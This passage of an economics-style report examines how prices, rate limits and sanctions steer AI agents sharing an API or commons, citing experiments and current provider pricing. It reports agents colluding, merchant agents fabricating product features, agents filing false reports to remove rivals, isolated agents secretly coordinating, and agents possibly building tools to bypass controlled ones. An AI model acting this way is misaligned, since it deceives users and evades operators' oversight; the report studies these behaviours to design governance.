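| Warnings, fines and suspensions | 6% | 66,815 |

The ban alone made little difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it than without it. The sanctions worked with every combination of models. The system took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, and issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. In the theory, agents read the rule, see that overuse would leave them worse off, and comply from the start. In the experiment, they mostly had to be penalized before they complied. The agents under sanctions also received a notice every round about their status and the penalties they risked, so the experiment can't show how much the fines would have achieved without these reminders.

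Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, provide evidence on reminders. Their agents are merchants that write product listings and can win sales by inventing features. Even with an instruction to be honest, agents under competitive pressure had fabrication rates of 63–80%. The platform can't check the claims, so it lowers a merchant's reputation, and with it the merchant's sales, according to customers' complaints:

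$$P = c\,(1 + \lambda r)\,\max(0,\; D - \tau).$$

In this proportional rule, $D$ is the complaint rate, $\tau$ is the rate the platform tolerates because some satisfied customers complain by mistake, $r$ is the merchant's reputation, and $c$ sets the overall strength. The factor with $\lambda$ makes the penalty harsher for trusted merchants, whose customers check claims less carefully.

Merchants on all the models tested invented far fewer features when lying reduced their sales than when it carried no penalty. But the change came from a short note, shown only after a merchant's score had fallen, that instructed it to reconsider what might have caused the drop. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning. An API operator might therefore influence agents more with an error message explaining why their requests are slow than with a limit described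 in the documentation.

Agents given the same payoffs can behave differently depending on how those payoffs are presented. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models often reversed their behaviour when the prompt changed from English to Vietnamese. The theory predicts no difference, because translating the rules leaves the incentives unchanged.

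### Weighing the consequences

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a public goods game, in which agents show restraint by giving. In each of 15 rounds, seven agents received 20 tokens each and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so giving helped the group but left the giver with less. Each agent also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group had 20 more tokens to spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent could either give another member 1 token or take away 3.

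| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Agents giving 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, behaved most like the selfish agents the theory assumes. Llama and GPT-4o nearly always joined the sanctioning group but gave far more rewards than punishments, so fear of punishment probably doesn't explain their generosity. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. If the pattern still holds, the agents that most need a price or a threat are also the most likely to calculate its effect.

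The o3-mini agents in the last row contributed a good deal, but they punished so often that they ended up with less than the 40 tokens per round each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment destroyed 4 tokens, including the punisher's cost.

Smaller models may not respond to punishment at all. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran a similar game with groups of four for ten rounds, using versions of the open model Qwen 2.5 with up to 32 billion parameters. When people play this game, the chance to punish each other raises their final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. When the models had that chance, their contributions fell slightly. The models also did not change their behaviour in a round that the prompt identified as the last, unlike the Gemini agents in Yao and colleagues' experiment. An agent that ignores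 how many rounds remain may also ignore a threat to its future access.

An agent's instructions can also outweigh the penalty. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied agents running on Grok in a simulated town where others could report their crimes. Sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. But one agent, whose prompt encouraged conflict, committed most of the crimes, so the result is weak evidence of how an agent with an ordinary task would respond. The researchers had also designed the alternative they compared with sanctions, a system that blocks harmful actions in advance. A customer who tells an agent to finish a job whatever it costs could make that agent similarly hard to deter.

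### Excluding agents from a commons

Much of the work on shared resources builds on GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which language-model agents harvest a resource that regrows, such as fish in a lake. *Draining the Energy Commons* notes that most groups failed to preserve the resource. In a later version, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents could propose and vote on their own rules over 12 rounds, including rules that removed a member. Being able to set rules raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when the resource was plentiful, but the advantage disappeared when there was too little to support all five agents.

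Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied removal in three settings, including a fishery with 4 to 20 agents. Training or prompts inclined half the agents in each group to break the rules, and agents could report each other for doing so. Under the simplest scheme, any report led to removal, and some agents used reports to get rid of rivals. In the fishery, when the prompt told half the agents to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the group within three rounds. The most reliable scheme gave less weight to agents with a record of false reports and penalised each further false report more heavily.

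Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each scheme removed the right agents, but not whether the threat of removal deterred the others from misbehaving. An API operator can see usage in its own logs, so it doesn't need agents to report each other for sending too many requests. It would need to guard against false reports if it also acted on customers' complaints.

### The missing comparison

No study seems to have compared how AI agents respond to a price and to a conditional threat in the same environment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested threats without a price. In *LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025), a Pigouvian tax shifted a simulated economy from farming alone to a mixture of farming and fishing. But the researchers built the tax into the payoffs and then computed the equilibrium, so the result doesn't show how an agent responds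 when it reads about a charge.

A direct test could start with the two-agent service from the running example and then move to ten agents. Some groups would have no rule, and others a stated limit with no consequences for exceeding it. The rest would face a Pigouvian price, a maximum-punishment rule or a proportional rule, all designed to hold each agent to 3 units. The researchers would return each agent's payments to the others, so that compliance yields 18 under every rule. They would describe the rules at equal length and show the agents only total use.

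How much agents use the service in the first round would show how they respond to a rule they have only read about. Their use in later rounds would also reflect experience. In some groups, the researchers would announce the threat but not carry it out, to see how long the announcement alone works. They would need to repeat the experiment with several models and differently worded prompts, and to report welfare both counting payments as losses and counting them as transfers. The theory predicts 3 units per agent under all three enforced rules, so any difference in results between the rules would show where it fails.

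### Learning by trial and error

In all but one of the experiments described so far, the models did not change during the game. They reacted to text, which included the rules and often a record of earlier rounds. The exception was the solver–auditor experiment, which used reinforcement learning to adjust the models after each attempt according to the score, but those models didn't share a resource.

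An agent that reads and understands a threat can comply without seeing the operator carry it out, but a trial-and-error learner learns about the penalty only by receiving it. If it always complies during training, its scores contain no information about the penalty. If it sometimes overuses the service and nothing happens, it learns that overuse scores higher (20.25 versus 18). The developer therefore has to apply the penalty during training, although a simulated one is enough.

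Agents that learn from experience respond slowly to rare penalties, even heavy ones. Suppose an agent gains 2.25 each time it overuses the service, with an 11% chance of losing 22.5. Overuse loses slightly on average, so an agent that can work this out will comply. But a learner has nearly a one-in-three chance of overusing the service ten times without a penalty. Becker's advice to check rarely and punish heavily is therefore better suited to agents that calculate expected losses than to agents that learn from experience.

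The shape of the penalty matters too. In the running example, suppose one agent stays at 3 while the other learns by making small changes and keeping those that raise its payoff. The table shows the learner's payoff under three rules.

| Learner's use | Complete shutdown | 0.6 units of useless load | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 | 17.6 | 13.5 |
| 4.2 | 0 | 17.6 | 15.1 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 17.2 | 17.5 |
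| 3.1 | 0 | 16.4 | 18.0 |
| 3.0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Under the threat of a shutdown, the learner's payoff is zero at every use above 3, so small changes in use don't show it which way to move. Under the milder threat, the payoff peaks at a use of 4.2 and falls as the learner cuts back further, until it jumps to 18 at the target. A learner that takes only small steps would settle at 4.2 and incur the penalty indefinitely. Under the proportional rule, every small cut raises the payoff, so the learner has a gradient to follow. A price per unit works in the same way. A learner that makes large random jumps might also find the target under either threat, but only by luck.

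### Payments that shrink over time

Learners may also settle at a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. Zhang and colleagues prove that an outsider can steer them to the better one with payments that average almost nothing in the long run. They assume that an agent's regret, the total extra it would have earned by sticking to its best single strategy, grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

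Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Each agent gets a small bonus $\alpha$ for every round in which it plays its part in the target, plus 1 if another agent doesn't, to cover any loss. Playing its part is then at least $\alpha$ better than any alternative, whatever the others do. Each round in which it deviates adds at least $\alpha$ to its regret, so an agent with total regret $R$ can deviate in at most about $R/\alpha$ rounds.

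With a large bonus, agents reach the target quickly, but the outsider keeps paying a lot. Agents can ignore a small bonus for longer, and the outsider has to compensate those that comply. Zhang and colleagues balance the two costs by making the bonus smaller when the game is longer. For two agents whose total regret is at most the square root of the number of rounds, the bound on the average payment to each agent is 0.57 after 10,000 rounds and 0.18 after a million. These are worst-case bounds, so actual payments could be much lower, but the bound shrinks slowly as the game gets longer.

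A fixed total budget fails because the agents' total regret can keep growing, provided it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The agents can therefore ignore the payments often enough to exhaust the budget, then stay at the poor equilibrium.

The method works only if the target is already an equilibrium, so the operator of a crowded API would first need a price or a threat to make it one. Payments could then lead the agents away from the overloaded outcome that some threats don't eliminate. The agents would also have to keep learning, but Teo's models didn't adjust to what the others did from round to round, and an agent with a fixed model isn't guaranteed to have low regret.

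The operator may not know in advance how large the payments should be. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) proposes that the operator first experiment to find out which payments change an agent's choices, then use them to make the agent account for the harm it does. If the agent learns well enough and explores its options, the average loss of welfare shrinks to zero over time. The model has a single agent whose actions affect the operator, so it doesn't cover agents that also respond to one another.

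### Redesigning the agent

A developer can respond to a price or a threat by changing the agent. Mumcu and Yilmaz tested their proposal to make agents give weight to the group's welfare, using five agents that shared a resource for 20 steps. With five different small models, overload was common at low weights and fell sharply near the predicted weight of 0.85. However, the language models only suggested levels of use, and a formula scored the suggestions and selected the best. The result therefore mainly confirms the arithmetic and is little evidence of whether a model would show such restraint by itself.

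A redesigned agent also needs customers who want it. In the running example, a customer choosing between an agent that uses 3 and one that uses 4 faces the same prisoner's dilemma as the agents. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that platforms should therefore try to influence which agents customers deploy. In their main example, two customers choose agents to bargain over a contract, and one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool raises that customer's payoff by 0.05 but lowers the other's by 0.72, so banning it raises the total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47.

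Madmon and Tennenholtz treat a ban as an extremely high charge, and they note that a promise of payment can sometimes steer customers without the platform having to pay. Either method takes effect only as fast as customers and developers react. An agent that reads a new price can adjust its next request, but retraining an agent or persuading customers to replace it takes much longer.

### When agents act together

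Two or more agents may gain by departing from the target together, because a Nash equilibrium only rules out gains for an agent that departs alone. In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that many supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated and acted together. Agents may not need to exchange messages to coordinate. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, agents coordinated through their bids alone, and each estimated the other's payoff by assuming it was similar to its own.

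In the bidding game, two agents that both bid 0.5 would do better if both lowered their bids to 0.1, because each agent's payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. But if only one agent lowers its bid, its payoff falls to 0.23.

Joint overuse is easier to deter than overuse by a single agent, provided that the operator penalises any departure from the target. A group bears more of the congestion it causes than a single agent does, so it has less to gain. In the running example with ten agents, the operator must threaten to add 2.8 units of useless load to deter one agent, but only about 0.5 to deter a group of five.

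Some rules do let agents gain by deviating together. One version of conditional intervention, described earlier, punishes an agent only if it departs from the target alone. Suppose three agents share the service and the target is 2 units each, which gives each agent a payoff of 12. If two of them move to 2.5 units together, the operator does nothing. Their payoffs rise to 12.5 each, and the third agent's falls to 10.

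Agents can also gain by jointly using too little. Under the ambient charge described earlier, each of the two agents pays 3 for every unit of total use above 6 and receives 3 for every unit below it. Neither gains by cutting back alone. But if both cut their use from 3 to 1.5, each gets 13.5 from the service and a subsidy of 9, for a total of 22.5 instead of 18. The operator pays out 18, and total use falls to 3, half the threshold. The operator can prevent this by charging for use above 6 and paying nothing for use below it.

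## What do shared AI services use today?

Most AI providers charge a fixed price per token and cap each customer's usage. Neither the price nor the cap depends on how busy the service is. In late 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek comes closest to Pigouvian pricing, because it charges extra during busy hours. OpenAI and Google come closest to conditional intervention when they slow down some premium requests during congestion.

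| Instrument | Type | Does it depend on the harm to others? |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token | Price | Only through the size of the request |
| Discount for work that can wait | Price | Roughly |
| Higher price in busy hours | Price | Roughly, by timetable |
| Maximum requests or tokens per minute | Constant limit | No |
| Monthly spending cap | Constant limit | No |
| Refusing traffic that grows too fast | Conditional intervention | Partly |
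| Slowing premium requests during congestion | Conditional intervention | Yes |
| Suspending an account for misuse | Conditional intervention | Depends on the misuse |

### Prices

According to OpenAI's *Pricing*, GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens in September 2026. Input that the service had already processed and stored cost a tenth as much to read again. For very long prompts, the price rose to $20 for input and $75 for output. These different rates partly resemble the separate prices that Zhu proposes, but they don't depend on how busy the servers are.

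OpenAI and Google charge half as much for requests that can wait. OpenAI's *Flex processing* answers more slowly and occasionally refuses requests. Google's *Flex inference* runs on off-peak capacity, and Google may drop requests when the service is busy. A request that runs only when there is room delays few others, so the discount reflects the smaller harm to other users. But the discount is small compared with the difference in delay. In the earlier queue example, a request adds 90 seconds of delay for others at 90% load and only 2 seconds at 50%. Part of any price also has to cover the cost of computing, which remains when the service is quiet.

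Google also sells a faster tier, *Priority inference*, in which customers pay 75–100% more for requests that go ahead of standard ones. In the queue example at 90% load, a request that goes straight to the front takes 1 second instead of 10, and the delay it adds for others rises from 90 seconds to 99, or by 10%. At 50% load, that delay rises from 2 seconds to 3, or by 50%. The premium probably has more to do with what customers will pay for speed than with the extra delay to others.

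DeepSeek began charging more during busy hours on 17 August 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* sets the busy-hour price at twice the off-peak price, from 9:00 to 12:00 and 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time on weekdays. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek breaks China's AI price war with peak-hour surge pricing* (2026), the company said it wanted "better distribution of resources" and steadier service. Owners can plan around this timetable, but the price doesn't rise during an unexpected rush on a Sunday, and it doubles during the scheduled hours even when hardly anyone is using the service.

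DeepSeek's prices also rose for reasons unrelated to the time of day. In July it planned to charge 2 yuan per million output tokens for its lighter V4 model in quiet hours and 4 yuan in busy hours. By August these prices had risen to 4.5 and 9 yuan, so the quiet-hour price was higher than the busy-hour price planned in July. Only the difference between the two August prices could be a charge for congestion.

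### Limits and slowdowns

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer on the Start tier can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 4,000 requests and 500,000 new input tokens a minute. The allowance refills continuously, and the API refuses requests that exceed it. The limit is the same at all hours. Anthropic describes its limits as maximums, not guaranteed minimums, so customers could together overload the service even if each stayed within its limit.

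The Start tier also has a spending cap of $500 a month. A customer that reaches it gets no more service until the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit. The cutoff depends only on how much the customer has spent, though it may feel like a suspension. Customers that spend the same amount reach the cap at the same point, whether they run their jobs at night or in the busiest hours.

OpenAI's *Rate limits* says the company limits requests partly because of an externality, since a customer that sends too many "could bog down the API for everyone else". Failed requests also count towards the limit, so an agent that keeps resending a refused request uses up the allowance it is waiting for. This adds a small penalty for overuse to a plain cap, and gives agents a reason to avoid the aggressive retries that could defeat a packet-dropping rule like the one Gai and colleagues designed.

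Both companies also refuse requests when a customer's traffic grows too fast. At OpenAI this can happen even when the customer is well within its ordinary limits. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute should grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, which would allow about 5 million after an hour. The exact threshold varies with the model and the amount of traffic, which makes it harder for an agent to predict a refusal.

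Of these rules, OpenAI's rule for its premium tier comes closest to conditional intervention. OpenAI's *Fast mode* offers answers up to 2.5 times as fast, at double the standard price for GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, the company may move some of a customer's requests to standard speed if fast mode is performing poorly and that customer's traffic is growing too quickly. Both conditions must hold, so the rule doesn't penalise rapid growth when there is spare capacity. Google similarly moves priority requests to its standard tier if they exceed a limit that varies with congestion.

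The penalty is mild because both companies charge only the standard price for a slower answer. Suppose a fast answer is worth 13 cents to a customer and costs 10, while a standard one is worth 7 and costs 5. A downgrade reduces the customer's gain from 3 cents to 2. A customer that values speed only slightly more than it costs would lose even less, and might not bother to slow its growth.

Providers can also suspend accounts for misuse, such as attacks on other systems. In Cooter's terms, this is a sanction rather than a price. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that, for its own research models, it can use a system called Control Room to stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

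### GitHub Copilot's move from limits to prices

GitHub used to give subscribers to Copilot, its coding assistant, a monthly allowance of "premium requests". A quick question and a coding session that ran for hours could use the same number of requests, so customers had little reason to keep sessions short. GitHub paid much of the extra computing cost. It then tightened its limits for individuals and paused some new business subscriptions to protect the service.

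On 1 June 2026, Copilot began to charge for tokens instead. A $10 monthly subscription now includes $10 of credits, which customers spend at each model's published API rate (GitHub, 2026, *GitHub Copilot is moving to usage-based billing*). OpenAI's rates for GPT-5.6 Terra are $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, so a question with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output costs one cent. A session that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 costs $5.20, more than half the month's credits.

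GitHub used to let customers who ran out of premium requests continue with a cheaper model. Now they have to buy more credits or stop. GitHub also promised to loosen its usage limits once the new billing began, and said that charging for use would reduce the need to restrict heavy users. A price can replace part of a limit even if it isn't set at the Pigouvian level. GitHub's rates are based on the cost of running each model, and they don't rise when Copilot is busy.

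The credits also weaken the price's effect. A customer who expects to have credits left at the end of the month pays nothing extra for another request. For businesses, GitHub pools the credits of all employees, which creates a new shared resource. A company with 100 subscriptions at $19 has a pool of $1,900. If one employee's agent runs a $20 session, it uses more than that employee's share, but the average share falls by only 20 cents. Administrators can prevent this by setting a budget for each user.

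### Scheduling many agents behind one limit

A customer who runs many agents on one API account faces a similar problem. In *HIVEMIND*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) describe a program that sits between the agents and the API and decides when to forward each request. They built it after running 11 coding agents at once on a single Anthropic account. Three agents crashed after connection errors, having used about 45,000 tokens each. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart.

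HiveMind uses information attached to each response to track how much of the provider's limit remains, and pauses the agents when the limit is nearly reached. It also keeps its own count of requests and tokens over the past minute, so it can track the limit before the first response arrives.

To respond to delays, it adjusts $c$, the number of requests that may run at the same time:

$$c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c_t + 0.5 & \text{if the average delay is within the target,} \\ c_t / 2 & \text{if the delay is too long or a request fails,} \end{cases}$$

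within a fixed minimum and maximum. The default settings for Anthropic allow at most five requests at once and aim for an average delay of three seconds. If four requests are running and the delay passes three seconds, HiveMind reduces $c$ to two. It then raises $c$ by half a request at a time, so it takes four steps to get back to four. Computers on the internet use the same method to avoid overloading a network.

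When a request fails for a temporary reason, HiveMind retries it after a delay that roughly doubles with each attempt. If at least half of the last 20 requests have failed, it rejects all new requests for ten seconds and then lets one through as a test. This gives an overloaded service time to recover.

Agyemang and colleagues tested HiveMind on a simulated API with seven combinations of agents and conditions.

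| Test | Agents that failed without HiveMind | Agents that failed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 agents | 0% | 0% |
| 10 agents | 100% | 10% |
| 20 agents | 100% | 10% |
| 50 agents | 100% | 0% |
| 11 agents, random errors | 73% | 18% |
| 20 agents, random errors and a tighter limit | 100% | 10% |
| 10 agents, sudden delays | 100% | 0% |

They then repeated the 11-agent test with parts of the program switched off. Without retries, seven agents failed. With only the cap on simultaneous requests left on, nine failed. Removing either the cap or the tracking of rate limits made no difference, because the other parts compensated. With the full program, no agents failed, compared with two in the first set of tests, so the results vary from run to run.

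The tests probably exaggerate HiveMind's benefit. The simulated agents gave up at the first error that reached them, but OpenAI's official software libraries already retry temporary failures. Agyemang and colleagues argue, plausibly but without testing it, that agents retrying separately may all return at once and overload the API again. On two real servers running small local models, all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind.

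HiveMind also doesn't have to give agents a reason to wait, because they all work for one owner, who wants every task finished and controls when each request goes out. Separate customers might not cooperate. Suppose two customers each use HiveMind, and delays exceed the target whenever they have more than eight requests running between them. If both leave the slowdown on, each averages about three requests at a time. If one switches it off and keeps five running, the other is the only one to slow down and averages about 2.3. The first customer gains by ignoring congestion, as an agent in the running example does.

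HiveMind's priority system has the same weakness. It serves critical tasks first and, within each priority level, favours tasks it expects to use fewer tokens. A single owner has no reason to misstate the importance of its own tasks, but separate customers might all mark theirs as critical.

### Limits on tools and agent budgets

Agents also share search engines, databases and computers that run code. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, plus the cost of the tokens they return, and 3 cents for up to 20 minutes on its smallest hosted computer. These prices discourage waste, but the price of a search is the same whether the search service is busy or idle.

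Whether a tool call is harmful may also depend on what the agent did before it. Reading a database may be fine, and so may sending an email, but an agent that does one after the other could be leaking confidential data. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy propose checking each action beforehand with a policy engine outside the agent. The engine uses the agent's identity, its past actions, the proposed action and the state of the organisation to estimate the probability that the action would break a rule.

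An operator could use this estimate to decide whether to let an action pass, hold it for human approval or block it. If a violation would cost $1,000 and a $5 review always catches it, holding the action is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above 0.5%. The same approach could limit the use of a shared tool. An engine might allow an agent's first three attempts at a failing database query, hold the fourth and block the tenth.

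Like a fixed cap, a block gives the agent no reason to stop trying, and the agent may look for another route. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents towards unexpected behaviour, and that an agent able to write code might build its own email tool to avoid a controlled one. Their proposal is conceptual, with no experiments, so it is unclear how often this would happen or how accurately an engine could estimate the risk.

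An owner can also give an agent a contract with a fixed resource budget, such as a number of tokens or tool calls. HiveMind warns an agent that has used 85% of its token budget, and at 100% it saves the agent's work and stops it. OpenAI lets customers choose between a spending alert, which leaves the agent running, and a hard limit, which makes the API refuse further requests. A hard limit is more reliable than an instruction to spend less, because a program outside the agent enforces it. But it protects other customers only indirectly, because owners choose budgets to suit their own costs.

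### Combining prices and limits

Copilot's combination of included credits and paid extra use resembles the free allowance described earlier, under which compliant agents paid nothing. An operator could also raise the price with each block of use, so that the heaviest users pay the most per token. This would discourage very large jobs, but congestion depends on everyone's combined use at a given time, so one heavy user at night may do less harm than a thousand light users at ten in the morning.

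*Effluent Charges and Licenses under Uncertainty* (1976), by the economists Marc Roberts and Michael Spence, explains why combining a price with a limit can work better than using either alone. In their scheme, a regulator that doesn't know what it will cost firms to reduce pollution issues a fixed number of tradable licences. Firms pay a penalty for each unit of pollution beyond their licences and receive a subsidy for each licence they don't use. Firms can pay the penalty if cutting pollution turns out to be very expensive, and the subsidy encourages them to cut more than the licences require if it turns out to be cheap.

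Pure limits and pure prices are both special cases of this scheme. A pure limit has no subsidy and a penalty too high for anyone to pay, while a pure price has a subsidy equal to the penalty. The best mixture therefore does at least as well as the best version of either, and often does better.

On a crowded AI service, a price can handle normal loads while a cut-off prevents dangerous ones. This example uses the earlier queue in which agents always have more requests to send. Suppose each request is worth 25 in an ordinary hour and 100 in a busy one, both kinds of hour are equally common, and the operator must set its rule before knowing which is coming. The table shows welfare per second, counting payments as transfers.

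| Rule | Ordinary hour | Busy hour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge of 20 | 16.0 | 19.8 | 17.9 |
| Charge of 90 | 0 | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| Limit of 87% load | 15.1 | 80.3 | 47.7 |
| Charge of 20 and a cut-off at 90% load | 16.0 | 81.0 | 48.5 |

In the ordinary hour, the charge of 20 leads agents to stop at 80% load, where a sender loses 5 to delay and pays 20 in charges, which together equal the value of the request. In the busy hour, the same charge is far too low, and agents would push the load to almost 99%. The cut-off stops them at 90%, the best load for that hour. Combining the charge with the cut-off therefore gives the best possible result in both hours.

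The mixture does much better than any single charge, but it beats the limit alone by only about 2% here because a limit works well when harm rises steeply, as Weitzman's argument predicts. The mixture would still drive everyone away in the earlier quiet hour, when requests are worth only 4. The operator could fix this by charging 2 until the load reaches 50% and 20 above that. Adding more steps would bring the schedule closer to a charge that follows the load continuously.

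The cut-off doesn't reduce welfare in this example partly because every request is worth the same, so it doesn't matter which ones the operator refuses. If some requests were worth much more than others, refusing them at random would turn away some of the most valuable. A higher charge just below the cut-off would discourage the least valuable requests first, and the operator could keep the cut-off for sudden surges.

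A price can also make a threat easier to carry out. With a hundred agents on the API in the running example, an operator that relies on intervention alone must be able to add 4.9 units of useless load to keep total use at 6. If it also charges 3 per unit, about half the Pigouvian price, it needs only 2.2 units. The charge removes much of the gain from overuse, so a milder penalty is enough to deter it.
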